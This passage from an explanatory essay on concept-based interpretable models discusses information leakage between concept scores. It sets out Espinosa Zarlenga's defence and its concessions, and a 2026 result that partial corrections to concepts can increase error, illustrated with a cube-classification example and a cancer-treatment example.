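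He also argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, whether it leaks or not. I think this confuses missing information about the bird with missing information about how the model reached its answer. If a leak-free model classifies a bird as a crow, its concept scores fully account for that answer, even when the answer is wrong because the list lacked a necessary attribute. With the hybrid model, a person can read all 22 scores and still not know why it predicted a crow. Which problem is worse depends on whether the person needs an accurate answer or needs to check how the model reached it.

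Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the second need. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the "grade" score also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. A separate residual would keep that information out of the grade score, although the doctor still couldn't interpret the residual.

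*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position between the two. It accepts that controlled leakage about the task can be useful when concepts are insufficient, but says that leakage from one concept into another is always undesirable. This fits Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition fairly well, since both require each concept's information to stay with that concept.

### What the defence concedes

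Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can be harmful. In his own experiments on the reduced CUB, some leaky models barely responded to interventions until he added the extra loss. He accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. He also concedes that localisation is hard to optimise directly, and hypothesises that it appears anyway because networks prefer simple solutions.

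The most important concession is that even a representation that meets both conditions doesn't guarantee useful interventions, because the label predictor may ignore the concept scores or combine them badly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves this by constructing cases in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concept still increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount.

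In the construction, the concept prediction is wrong with probability *p*, and sufficiency falls short by the entropy of an event with that probability, which is 0.08 bits for *p* = 0.01. The error can grow without limit because the theorem uses squared error on a numerical label. An intervention can't reduce classification accuracy by more than 100 percentage points, but it can still make a model worse.

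The added loss is also weak because it trains the model for the case where a person corrects every concept, while someone using a model with 112 bird attributes will probably correct only a few. Under the match rule from the eight-image grid, with size in place of position, an object is a cube if it is red and large or blue and small. Suppose a model mistakes a large red cube for a small blue one, so that both concepts are wrong but the predicted shape is right. If a person corrects only the colour, the concepts now describe a small red object, and the model predicts a sphere. Correcting the size as well restores the right answer.

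This can happen without leakage, so a harmful partial correction is not by itself evidence of leakage. Verghese and colleagues found that harm was associated with incomplete concept lists. They also found that Espinosa Zarlenga's loss reduced harm after full corrections but did not reliably prevent it after partial ones, so they added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the task loss. Combining this penalty with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller while preserving concept and task accuracy.
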